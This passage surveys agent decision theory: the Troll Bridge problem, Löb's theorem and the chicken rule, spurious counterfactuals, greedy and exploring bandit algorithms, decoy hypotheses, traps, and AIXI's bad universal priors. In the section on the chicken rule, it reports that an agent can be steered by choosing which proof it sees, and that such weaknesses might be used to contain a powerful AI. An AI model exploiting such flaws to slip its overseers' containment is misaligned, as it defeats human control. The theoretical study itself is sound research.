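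The agent in this version gives probability 0 to any statement it can disprove. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability of staying away is 0, it stays away. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays away if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0. With C as before, the argument runs as follows.

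1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It must have crossed either because crossing had the higher conditional expectation or because its probability of crossing was 0.
3. Since C is provable, the agent gives probability 0 to crossing and getting anything other than −10. If its probability of crossing is positive, the conditional expectation of crossing is therefore −10, which is worse than the 0 for staying away.
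4. So its probability of crossing must have been 0, and the chicken rule made it cross.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. So if C is provable, C is true, and the agent's system can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, C is provable. The conditional expectation of crossing is −10, and the agent stays away.

Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its logic is faulty and will trigger the chicken rule. If crossing were independent of such a fault, its expected utility would be 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98, and the agent should cross. But C implies that the agent crosses only if the rule is triggered. Its probability of crossing is therefore at most 0.001, and every possibility in which it crosses ends in an explosion. If the agent instead puts the chance of a fault at one in a billion, crossing becomes even less likely, but the probability of an explosion given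 that it crosses remains 1.

The size of the damage doesn't matter either. If being blown up had a utility of −0.000001, the conditional expectation of crossing would also be −0.000001, which is still below 0. The agent would therefore give up an almost certain 10 to avoid a trivial harm. Casper (2020) writes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that the agent's counterfactual expectations should arguably match what it thought before it began this reasoning, since the reasoning ends by discrediting the logic it relies on.

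This version assumes the agent knows everything that follows from its axioms, which no real agent does. Demski says the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, and to find this one eventually. A commenter objected that C might then be provable without the agent ever seeing the proof, so step 3 would fail. Replacing "provable" with "provable within the agent's limits" fixes step 3, but Löb's theorem then no longer applies in its usual form. Demski replied that Andrew Critch has proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. He granted that it needs further assumptions, because nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

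### What experience can teach

Forced trials don't show the agent that the bridge is safe to cross deliberately. A random trial isn't a good reason to cross, so Demski lets the troll blow up the bridge on trials as well. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide what to do on 1% of rounds. If C is provable for a given round, the agent will cross on that round only because of a trial or the chicken rule. The bridge blows up in either case, so C is true, and Löb's theorem again makes it provable.

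The trials then seem to confirm the agent's belief, because the bridge blows up every time a coin sends the agent across. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the underlying problem. An agent with forced exploration can take the same act at random or by choice, and the two may differ in ways that matter, such as how predictable the act is. As in Newcomb's problem, the random trials don't show what would happen if the agent crossed because it thought crossing was best.

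An agent based on a logical inductor may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 on nearly every round. According to Demski, it then finds the proof of C and stops crossing despite its long record of safe crossings, because it treats the proof as conclusive. He omits the derivation, however, and *passing troll bridge*, a forum post that examines the claim in detail, is more cautious. It concludes that the agent probably ends up refusing to cross if its probabilities jump to 1 as soon as something is proved. The standard kind of inductor also appears able to end up refusing, because of a loophole in its budget rules. Once the market has a proof of a statement, a trader who bets on it can't lose, so the budget no longer limits the bet. Even a trader with little money can then bet enough to outweigh every trader who disagrees.

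An ordinary reinforcement learner relies on past rewards and doesn't reason about proofs. Suppose it tosses a coin on 1% of rounds and otherwise takes the act with the higher estimate, and the troll blows up the bridge whenever a trial makes it cross. If it starts out thinking that crossing is worth 5, it crosses on 99% of rounds by choice and on another 0.5% because of the coin. Its average reward per crossing is

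(99 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) / 99.5 ≈ 9.9

so it keeps crossing. If it starts out thinking that crossing is worth −1, it crosses only on trials, gets −10 each time and never learns better.

This learner may do badly, but only if it starts with the wrong estimate. Demski's 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that it could cross safely. We could make every learner fail by having the troll also punish anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings. But then nobody could build up such a record and every crossing would be punished, so refusing would be sensible.

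Demski doesn't claim that an agent has to respect logic. He thinks a reinforcement learner might handle the bridge well by discarding internal models that fail there, but this wouldn't explain how an agent that does reason logically should think about crossing.

### With or without the chicken rule

All the arguments for refusing to cross rely on some version of the chicken rule, which supplies the bad reason for crossing. Removing the rule would avoid these arguments, but it was added to block spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

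Casper gives a short example of what goes wrong without it. Suppose that whenever an agent finds a proof that it will take an action, it takes that action, and that it knows this about itself. It can then prove "if it is provable that I take the $5, I take the $5". By Löb's theorem, it can prove that it takes the $5, so it does. The same argument works for the $10 or any other action, so the agent takes whichever action it first finds such a proof for. Someone else could control the agent by choosing which proof to show it.

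An agent that follows proofs about its own actions can be misled by spurious ones, and an agent that acts against such proofs can be kept off the bridge. Casper suggests people could use these weaknesses to contain a powerful AI system, although he doubts the weaknesses would last.

The two failures aren't equally serious. Demski points out that spurious proofs are much more common. They need no special environment, while Troll Bridge needs one that responds to the agent's reasons. An agent choosing between the two designs would therefore do better to keep the chicken rule. But Troll Bridge shows that the rule doesn't make logical conditionals a reliable guide to what an act would bring about, because even with the rule, the agent ends up with an absurd belief about an act it rejects.

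### Whether the refusal is sane

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning sounded sensible in plain words. In the commenter's version, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That means it has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge would then blow up, so the agent had better not cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. Suppose you can force checkmate in four moves by putting your queen in danger. You reason that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so you don't make the move. This seems to be the wrong way to judge a move, because you should work out where it leads before deciding whether making it would be foolish.

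When the commenter pressed him, Demski conceded that if your skill varies from day to day, a move you tend to make on bad days is evidence that you will play badly afterwards. He still rejected only the circular version of the argument, in which the move looks foolish because you would play badly after it, and you expect to play badly only because the move is foolish.

The agent that needs proofs can answer this charge. It never takes risks and can't know that the bridge is safe, so it has some independent reason to think that crossing would be a mistake. The agent that uses probabilities can't give this answer, because it can take calculated risks and had no reason to think crossing was foolish until it found a proof that depends on its own response to that proof. The plain-words defence therefore works only for the agent that needs proofs, whose refusal was reasonable anyway.

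Another commenter suggested that the agent's conditional is suited to predicting what follows from an observed action, but not to choosing an action. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is faulty and expect an explosion. To choose, however, the agent needs to know what crossing would cause if its logic is as it is now.

### Whether the problem is fair

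*Musings on Exploration* argues that the troll is unfair to agents that explore. One can design a troll to defeat nearly any method of exploration. If an agent explores when it expects to learn enough, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the expected value of the information is high. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual". Randomized trials are one of the best ways to learn about causes, so the post argues that there is no reason to expect good results when a troll sabotages the trials.

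The post made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and takes the best act under that hypothesis. A commenter replied that this method is still random. The author agreed that a troll could target it by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the act the agent ranked highest.

This is a good defence of forced exploration against a troll that punishes every trial, but it is weaker against the version with probabilities and no trials. In that version, the troll punishes only crossings that the chicken rule causes, and if the agent's logic is consistent, no proof ever triggers the rule. Such an agent would get 10 if it crossed because it expected to do well. Only its own conclusion about what crossing would mean keeps it off the bridge, since the troll hasn't taken away any source of evidence or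 made success impossible.

Demski concedes that the problem may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it. Although he doesn't expect trolls to be common, he uses the example to test theories of counterfactuals because it is much easier to see what a theory implies in a simple, outlandish case than in a complicated real one.

### Holding logic loosely

The argument would fail if the agent didn't treat proofs as conclusive. A commenter suggested that a sensible agent would think "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I'll be fine" and stop thinking before it found the proof. Demski objected that the agent needs a way to decide when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable.

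*passing troll bridge* offers a more precise solution. It modifies a logical inductor by limiting how many contracts each trader can buy or sell at once, and it has one wealthy trader bet on safe crossings. In this version, crossing safely is worth 1, being blown up 0 and staying away 0.5, so the agent crosses as long as the wealthy trader keeps the price of success above 50 cents. To push the price down, other traders would have to sell for at most 51 cents a contract that nearly always pays $1, so they would lose money on average. Even if a proof of an explosion turned up, they couldn't bet enough to change the agent's decision. "C is provable" then no longer implies "C is true", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and no such proof turns up.

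The post leaves one step unproved, that the other traders are very unlikely to become rich enough to win by luck. It also assumes that news of safe crossings reaches the market without bias. The modified market keeps all the good properties that the original inductor's designers proved. But it is no longer strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it by making rapidly growing bets on statements the market has already settled.

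This is why Demski finds the approach unprincipled. Making the market's prices agree with its proofs would remove an opportunity for easy profit, which is normally an improvement, but here it would make the agent's decisions much worse. Anyone who wants to let prices disagree with proofs only at the bridge needs a reason other than that the agent would otherwise fail there.

Changing the logic might avoid the problem. Eisenstat observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold if we replace "provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95". The usual proof combines statements that the system accepts, but two statements that are each 95% likely may have only a 90% chance of both being true, which is below the threshold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and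 presents two replacements that avoid this. Such logics could block the step that uses Löb's theorem, but the agent would still need a way to work out what would happen if it crossed.

### Counterfactuals that don't follow proofs

Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, in the broad sense of any theory that uses counterfactuals to choose. Such an agent can block the argument at the step from "the agent has proved that crossing brings −10" to "the agent wouldn't choose to cross". If its counterfactual expectation for crossing doesn't depend on logical conditionals, that expectation could still be 10 after the agent proved C. The agent would then cross because it expected to do well, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. C would be provable but false, so a sound system can't prove it.

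A commenter worried that an agent that had proved it would be blown up and still expected to cross safely would be ignoring conclusive evidence, and might do the same in other situations. Demski answered that any solution has to accept something like this, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will refuse to cross. The problem is also less serious than it looks, because the agent's counterfactuals would conflict with its proofs only if it proved C, which it never does. When it does cross, it gets the 10 it expected, and each further crossing supports its expectation.

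The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations of crossing differ. Demski thinks this would make the problem unfair. EDT agents don't cross, and the troll would punish any agent that reasoned differently from them, so no agent could get across.

This reply also fits the betting argument that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal. Once there is no proof of C, the conditional expectation of crossing can also be 10, so a bookie has no difference to exploit. But Demski's example assumes that both expectations are 10. An agent that doesn't calculate its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones needs another way to make them equal.

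## When an agent that never explores still learns to act well

In Newcomb's problem and at the troll's bridge, trials mislead the agent because someone responds to how it decides. Learning theory mostly studies simpler problems, in which an act has the same average reward regardless of who takes it or why. For these problems, mathematicians can say quite precisely when an agent doesn't need trials.

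The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent faces K levers. Each lever a has an average reward μ(a), which stays fixed and which the agent doesn't know. In each round the agent pulls one lever and sees only that lever's reward. If μ* is the highest average and aₜ is the lever pulled in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T × μ* − E[μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

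Good algorithms keep regret to a multiple of log T, which only doubles as T goes from a thousand to a million. An algorithm fails if its regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to T.

A greedy agent always pulls the lever with the highest average reward so far. Suppose lever A succeeds 80% of the time and lever B 50%, each success gives a reward of 1, and the agent starts with one trial of each. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, A fails and B succeeds, so A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average can fall after that but never reach 0, because B has succeeded once. The agent therefore never pulls A again, and on average it gets 0.3 less reward a round than A would give. Because this happens 10% of the time, it adds 0.03 a round to the agent's expected loss, or about 30,000 over a million rounds.

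### Starting with more data

The same accident becomes much rarer if the agent starts with more trials of each lever. With ten trials of each, the probability that A fails all ten is about one in ten million. But A doesn't have to fail every time for the agent to give up on it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) describes a more likely way for this to happen. The better lever's early average comes out too low, and the worse lever's average never drops below it. The greedy agent then stops trying the better lever, so that lever's average never changes.

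Suppose the levers succeed 55% and 50% of the time and the agent starts with 100 trials of each. The better lever's initial average is below 45% in roughly 2% of cases. In those cases, the worse lever's average has about a two-thirds chance of staying above 45% forever. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when the gap between two levers is at most about 1/√N, where N is the number of initial trials of each, the probability of failure is at least proportional to 1/√N. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces this bound only tenfold.

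A large enough gap would show up in the initial data, but the agent doesn't know the gap in advance. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any number of initial trials fixed beforehand, there is a bandit problem on which an agent that acts greedily afterwards has linear regret.

### Decoys

In these examples, the agent learns nothing about one lever by pulling another. But an agent often knows how levers are related, for example that two prices draw on the same customers. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, represent such knowledge as a list of hypotheses, one of them true, each giving a value to every lever. In each round, their greedy agent finds the hypothesis with the smallest total squared error on the data and pulls the lever with the highest value under that hypothesis.

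Take the same two levers, and consider two possible rivals to the truth:

| Hypothesis | Value of A | Value of B | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| A rival that agrees about B | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| A rival with the same total, 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |

Suppose the agent considers only the truth and the rival that agrees with it about B. The rival fits better whenever A's average is below 0.6, so a failure on either of A's first two pulls makes the agent switch to B. That happens with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Both hypotheses predict that B will succeed half the time, so B's results can't favor either one, and the agent never switches back.

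Now suppose the agent knows that the two values sum to 1.3 and considers only two hypotheses, the truth and the rival with that total. If A fails and B succeeds at the start, the agent again turns to B, but this time the rival predicts that B will succeed 80% of the time. As B's failures accumulate, the truth starts to fit better, and the agent returns to A after fewer than a dozen pulls on average. Because the agent knows the sum, pulling B also teaches it about A's value.

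Slivkins and colleagues call the rival in the first case a decoy. A decoy is a false hypothesis that ranks an inferior lever best but gives that lever its true value. A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the true value of any inferior lever is enough to show that it is inferior, because every hypothesis that gives the lever this value ranks some other lever higher. This holds exactly when the list contains no decoy.

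Their theorem covers any finite list of hypotheses. Let Γ be the smallest difference, ignoring zeros, between a lever's true value and its value under another hypothesis. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy agent's regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t)

whatever data it starts with, where T₀ is the number of initial trials and O(log t) means at most some constant times log t. The proof runs roughly as follows.

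1. Suppose the agent has pulled an inferior lever more than about K log t / Γ² times. The lever's average is then very probably within Γ/2 of its true value.
2. A hypothesis that gives this lever a different value is wrong about it by at least Γ, so it misses the observed average by at least Γ/2. Over so many pulls, this makes its total error larger than the truth's.
3. So the best-fitting hypothesis gives the lever its true value.
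4. Because the problem is self-identifiable, the lever is inferior under that hypothesis too, and the agent doesn't pull it.

If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each lever, then with some positive probability p it pulls the decoy's best lever forever, so its regret is at least p times the gap between that lever and the best one, multiplied by the number of rounds after the initial trials. In the proof, the trials of the other levers come out close to what the decoy predicts, and the average of the decoy's lever stays close to its true value from then on. These two events are independent and each has a positive probability, and if both occur, the decoy fits best in every round.

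The theorem therefore applies to every such problem, not just the worst ones, but it settles only how regret grows in the long run. The guaranteed p is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), with Γ now measured from the decoy. With two levers and a Γ of 0.1, K/Γ² is 200, so the guarantee allows failures too rare for anyone to see. Regret still grows linearly, because even a tiny loss per round eventually adds up to more than any multiple of log t.

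### Where decoys are common

Knowing a general rule about the values usually doesn't help. In a linear bandit, an act's value is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. Suppose each act sets a left switch and a right switch, and a switch adds its weight when up and subtracts it when down. The true weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so the best act puts both switches up and is worth 0.8. Putting the left switch up and the right one down is worth 0.4. That act would also be worth 0.4 if the weights were 0.2 and −0.2, but then it would be the best act. These false weights are therefore a decoy. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost every linear bandit has one, provided the agent's list covers a fine enough grid of weights.

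The same is true of Lipschitz bandits, where the agent knows only that similar acts have similar values. A decoy can be built from any inferior act with a positive value by keeping that value and letting the values of all other acts fall with distance from the act, as steeply as the Lipschitz condition allows, until they reach zero. The inferior act then looks like a peak. Someone setting a price could settle on an inferior one and never learn that a somewhat higher price would earn more.

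Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy choice works only where the problem is "so easy that any reasonable algorithm would succeed". They call an algorithm reasonable if it stops pulling a lever once the data has established the lever's value and shown it to be inferior. In a self-identifiable problem, this is enough to guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time. For example, an agent could try the levers in alphabetical order, staying with each until the data ruled it out.

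This explains the successes well, but the greedy agent also fails on some easy problems. In another of their examples, lever B is worth 1 and lever A is worth either 2 or 0.5. If A is worth 2, pulling it would soon prove it is the best lever, so a standard measure of difficulty rates the problem as easy as possible. Yet the greedy agent can get stuck on B, because the hypothesis that A is worth 0.5 is a decoy. If A is worth 0.5, the measure rates the problem as harder, but the greedy agent succeeds. The measure reflects how much reward an agent must give up on inferior levers to confirm which lever is best, whereas greedy choice works only if pulling an inferior lever reveals that it is inferior.

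### False beliefs without self-reference

A decoy is the learning-theory version of a spurious counterfactual, since in both cases a false belief about an act keeps the agent from testing it. The five-and-ten agent reaches its belief by reasoning about its own choice, while an agent stuck on a decoy was misled by unlucky data and needn't have any opinion about what it will do. Enough pulls of the neglected lever would correct the latter's belief, no matter who ordered them or why. This isn't true at the troll's bridge or in repeated Newcomb problems, where the theorem doesn't apply because rewards depend on how the agent chooses as well as on the act.

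### When the cases vary

Greedy choice works best when the act that looks best keeps changing with the circumstances. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of each case, called the context, before it acts, as a doctor sees each patient's records before choosing between two treatments. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove that the greedy rule's regret grows only as log T, the best rate any algorithm can achieve, if there are two acts, rewards are linear in the context and the contexts vary enough.

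Suppose each patient has a score x, with all values between −1 and 1 equally likely. Treatment A benefits a patient by a × x and treatment B by b × x, and the doctor has to learn a and b. Whatever the current estimates, A looks better for every patient on one side of zero, and B for every patient on the other. A doctor who always chooses the treatment that looks better therefore gives each one to half the patients, and learns about both. If the estimates start out the wrong way round, the doctor gives each treatment to the wrong half at first, but soon corrects the estimates from the results.

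Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. For every vector u, the contexts x with xᵀu ≥ 0 must vary in every direction. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ; xᵀu ≥ 0] must be at least some λ₀ > 0, with the same λ₀ for every u. This expectation is the average of xxᵀ over all contexts, counting those with xᵀu < 0 as zero. The condition guarantees that each act looks best in at least a fixed share of cases and that the data on it is varied enough to estimate its weights.

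The condition excludes the ordinary case of a treatment that is better or worse by the same amount for everyone. Suppose B's benefit is b × x + c, and the doctor believes that c is −3 and that a and b are between −1 and 1. A then looks better for every patient, so nobody gets B and the doctor never finds out whether c is really −3. To handle such cases, Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts out greedy, tests whether the data on each act is varied enough, and switches to a standard method that explores if it isn't. Greedy-First achieves the best possible growth rate without assuming diversity.

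Small random variations in the contexts can be enough for a greedy agent to learn to act well. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the contexts and then add a small random disturbance to each. If one set of weights governs all the acts, the greedy rule needs no initial data, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. If each act has its own weights, the rule needs some initial trials of each act, though the number doesn't depend on T. Without those trials, regret can grow linearly. They study the question partly for ethical reasons, because a lender who explores makes loans it expects to go bad, and a doctor who explores gives a patient a treatment that looks worse, for the benefit of people who come later. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, under similar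 conditions, if the agent has a known prior over the weights, the greedy rule's average regret nearly matches the best that any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

The theory of decoys explains both results. If one set of weights governs all the acts and their descriptions vary enough, the outcomes determine all the weights however the agent chooses, so no decoy can exist. But if one act's value depends on a number that affects no other act, a hypothesis can be wrong about that number and right about everything the agent observes. Variety also isn't enough unless the agent can use a formula, such as a linear one, to infer from one case to another. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost all Lipschitz problems have decoys, even with contexts.

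In practice the greedy rule often does well. Bastani and colleagues cite a test by Alberto Bietti and others on 524 public datasets. In that test, the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them.

Some methods that count as greedy try varied acts because they use a random device. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies agents that pay a penalty for departing from a fixed, randomized reference policy. If the penalty is strong, the agent stays close to that policy and needs no additional exploration, but only because the policy's randomness already makes it try enough different acts. As the penalty weakens, the agent settles on fewer acts and deliberate exploration becomes useful again.

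### When time is limited

Linear regret matters less if the agent will stop after a few hundred rounds, as a clinical trial does. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy rule that gives each lever the score

(successes + α) / (pulls + β)

and pulls the lever with the highest score. Suppose α and β are both 4, as if each lever had already succeeded four times out of four. In the classic failure, A fails and B succeeds, so A's score is 4/5 = 0.8 and B's is 5/5 = 1. B's score now drifts towards 0.5. Once it falls below 0.8, often after B's second failure, the agent tries A again.

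The agent can get stuck on B for good only if A's score falls below 0.5, which requires A's failures to outnumber its successes by five at some point. If A succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of this ever happening is (0.2/0.8)⁵, or about one in a thousand, compared with at least one in ten under the plain greedy rule.

Zhou and colleagues split regret into two parts. One comes from getting stuck and is proportional to the number of rounds, and the other comes from giving inferior levers more chances early on. Larger values of α and β reduce the first part exponentially but increase the second. With a fixed end date, it can be worth accepting a small risk of getting stuck, because removing the risk entirely would require exploring throughout. In their simulations, well-tuned versions of the rule matched or beat leading exploring algorithms. The rule contains no deliberate trials, but the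 imaginary successes have a similar effect because they send the agent back to a lever that started badly.

### Learning from other people's choices

A group can also follow the greedy rule without any member intending to. For example, customers read reviews, buy whichever product looks best and post reviews of their own. Each customer acts sensibly, but a good product with unlucky early reviews may never get another buyer.

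Banihashem and colleagues allow customers to be biased. A customer's estimate of a product's quality may fall anywhere within √(η/n) of its average review, where n is the product's number of reviews and a larger η allows more bias. For any fixed η, the probability that all but a few customers choose the worse product is at least e^(−O(η)), so the total loss still grows in proportion to the number of customers. Pessimism doesn't help, but optimism does, because people whose estimates are at the top of the range are drawn to products with few reviews. Not everyone has to be an optimist, since the others can learn from the optimists' reviews. If a small, constant share of customers are optimists, and their η grows with the logarithm of the number of customers, the total loss grows at the best possible rate.

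Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, prove that the problem usually persists even when each person makes several choices and so could benefit from their own early experiments. Each agent in their model makes m choices between two options, sees everyone's earlier results and plans its own choices optimally. Each try carries a small penalty, and agents can skip a turn. One intended application is people who try a few prompts on an AI system and share what worked.

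Suppose each agent chooses twice and estimates an option's success rate as (successes + 1)/(tries + 2). If the better option fails on its first two tries, its estimate is 1/4, and one more success would raise it only to 2/5. As long as the other option's estimate stays above 2/5, no result from an agent's first choice would make the better option worth choosing second. No agent tries it, so later agents have the same data about it. For any fixed number of choices per agent, m, such learning failures have a positive probability and expected regret is linear, whether agents care about their total, best or worst result. The proven lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as m grows, but how fast the true probability falls is an open question.

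Agents that never deliberately explore can still learn about a neglected option if trying an option carries no penalty, they can't skip a choice, and only each agent's best result matters. An agent whose first choice succeeds then has nothing to gain or lose from its remaining choices. If it makes them at random, it sometimes tries the neglected option, and later agents learn from the result.

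## Exploring only when the information is worth the risk

A greedy agent gets stuck because it gives no weight to what it would learn from trying an action. An agent that plans ahead includes the value of that information in its choice, so it explores without a separate exploration rule.

Suppose a safe act yields a reward of 0.5 each round, and an unknown act yields either 0.8 every round or 0.1 every round, with equal probability. If only one round remains, the unknown act has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the agent takes the safe act. If two rounds remain, the agent can try the unknown act and then take whichever act is better. The second round then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, for a total of 0.45 + 0.65 = 1.10, compared with 1.00 for taking the safe act twice. Trying the unknown act lowers the expected reward by 0.05 in the first round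 and raises it by 0.15 in every later round.

Now suppose the unknown act also has a probability p of ending all reward for good. Learning theorists call this a trap, a state with permanently low reward that the agent can't leave. With T rounds left, a trial is worth making if

(1 − p) × (0.45 + 0.65 × (T − 1)) > 0.5 × T

With two rounds left, p must be below 0.09, and with ten rounds left, below 0.21. Over a very long horizon the limit levels off at 1 − 0.5/0.65, or about 0.23, because a longer future makes the information more valuable but also gives the agent more to lose.

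### Why forced trials end in disaster

Forced exploration does not depend on p. Suppose an agent has ten acts, one of them fatal, and picks an act at random on 1% of rounds. It then has a 0.001 chance of taking the fatal act each round, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the extreme case of an agent that would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

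Making the random trials rarer doesn't solve the problem, because trials frequent enough to be sure of reaching every good act are also sure to reach every fatal one. If the agent runs a trial in round t with probability 1/t, the expected number of trials still grows without limit, and the agent is certain to take the fatal act eventually. If the probability is 1/t², the expected total is fewer than two trials, so the agent may well survive but may never try the best act.

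An agent that plans ahead can stop exploring once it has an act that yields 0.8 and knows that no other act could yield more, because a further trial would have only downsides. It may still die, since it accepts a one-in-ten chance of ruin when p is 0.1, but only if the expected gain is large enough. The calculation is only as accurate as its value for p, which has to come from the agent's prior beliefs.

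### Giving up on the better act

Planned exploration can also stop too soon, even without traps. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, modelled a shop choosing between two prices as a gambler choosing between two slot machine levers. He showed that a seller who experiments optimally, but values later earnings less than present ones, may settle on the worse price forever.

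Suppose the current price earns 0.5 per customer. A new price would bring a sale worth 1 with probability either 0.6 or 0.3, and the seller thinks the two equally likely. Earnings from each customer count for 0.9 times as much as earnings from the one before. This multiplier is the discount factor. If q is the seller's current probability that the new price is the better one, trying it on the next customer has an expected cost of

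0.5 − (0.6q + 0.3 × (1 − q)) = 0.2 − 0.3q

Even if this single trial revealed the truth, the expected later gain would be only

q × 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.9q

If q is below one-sixth, the cost is larger than the gain, so the seller keeps the old price. It then learns nothing more about the new price, and q stays the same. Three refusals in a row lower q from 0.5 to 0.16, which is enough to make the seller stop. Even if the new price is better, the first three customers will all refuse it 6.4% of the time. Working out the whole plan shows that the seller should give up even earlier, if the first customer refuses, which happens 40% of the time when the new price is better.

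Unlike the greedy agent, this seller has weighed the information correctly. Any plan with more trials would have a lower expected value by the seller's own estimates. The result depends on discounting, as *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out. Kelly proved in 1981 that an agent following the undiscounted version of the standard optimal rule does learn which lever is best.

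An agent that can choose from a continuous range of acts may be bound to end up with a false belief. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study an agent that chooses a number x from an interval and observes α + βx plus random noise. It knows that the relationship is a straight line, starts with a bell-shaped prior over α and β, and updates by Bayes' rule. For every discount factor below 1, if the agent behaves optimally, it ends up with a wrong value for β with probability 1. The proof assumes that, for almost all values of α and β, the best act is unique and isn't a borderline case. Kaji and colleagues show that this assumption holds in their examples of advertising, pricing and controlling inflation.

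In the advertising example, x is the size of a campaign, which costs x²/2. Sales average 1 + x, so the best choice is x = 1, with an average payoff of 1.5. A firm that believes sales average 1.25 + 0.5x will choose x = 0.5. Its sales then average 1.5, just as it expects, so it sees no sign of its error, although its average payoff is only 1.375. The firm could discover the error by varying x, but small variations around the choice it thinks best cost little and provide little information. As it becomes more confident, its choices vary less, and the total variation is never enough to determine the slope. When Kaji and colleagues simulated very impatient firms (with a discount factor of 0.6) that started with a slope estimate of 0.5, the median estimate after 1,000 rounds was 0.53.

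Before its first act, an agent in this position is certain that it will end up with a wrong slope, yet it has no better plan. The general theorem doesn't establish how wrong the slope will be, so the loss may be small. Kaji and colleagues also show that an infinitely patient agent can learn the truth and still earn the best possible long-run average, because its losses from experimenting become negligible when averaged over an endless future.

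### Priors that forbid exploration

The standard idealization of an agent that plans ahead is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, usually more to simpler ones. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward, with no bonus for novelty. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI explores only when it expects to benefit, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

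An environment's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of language can prevent AIXI from ever exploring. The construction works for any policy a computer could follow, such as always pulling the second lever.

1. Start with an ordinary prior that covers every computable environment. Add one more environment, "hell", which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but pays nothing forever once the agent departs from it.
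2. Give hell and the ordinary prior weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.
3. As long as the agent follows the policy, both make the same predictions, so no observation changes this ratio.
4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a departure is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
5. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from it.

With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from its policy leads to hell, so it will keep following any policy that it expects to yield a reward of more than 0.01 per round. When predicting a sequence of bits, it might follow a policy that gets only a third of them right, even though random guessing would get half. The fear of hell is a spurious counterfactual that comes from the prior rather than from self-reference or bad luck. AIXI learns the true value only of the actions it takes.

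The theorem assumes finitely many acts and observations, and that the agent's discounting gives the future a finite total weight. It has exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts sequences well, because a threat about later rounds can't influence it. An agent whose horizon keeps growing also learns to act optimally if its prior contains only environments in which every state can be reached from every other.

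Leike and Hutter concede that such a prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for naturalness. Requiring that the prior's language translate easily into ordinary ones doesn't exclude it. With ε at 0.01, the biased language needs only seven extra bits to run any ordinary program, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration to AIXI, for example by Thompson sampling, which chooses hypotheses at random. This removes the dependence on the prior but brings back the danger of traps.

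### Agents that must try everything

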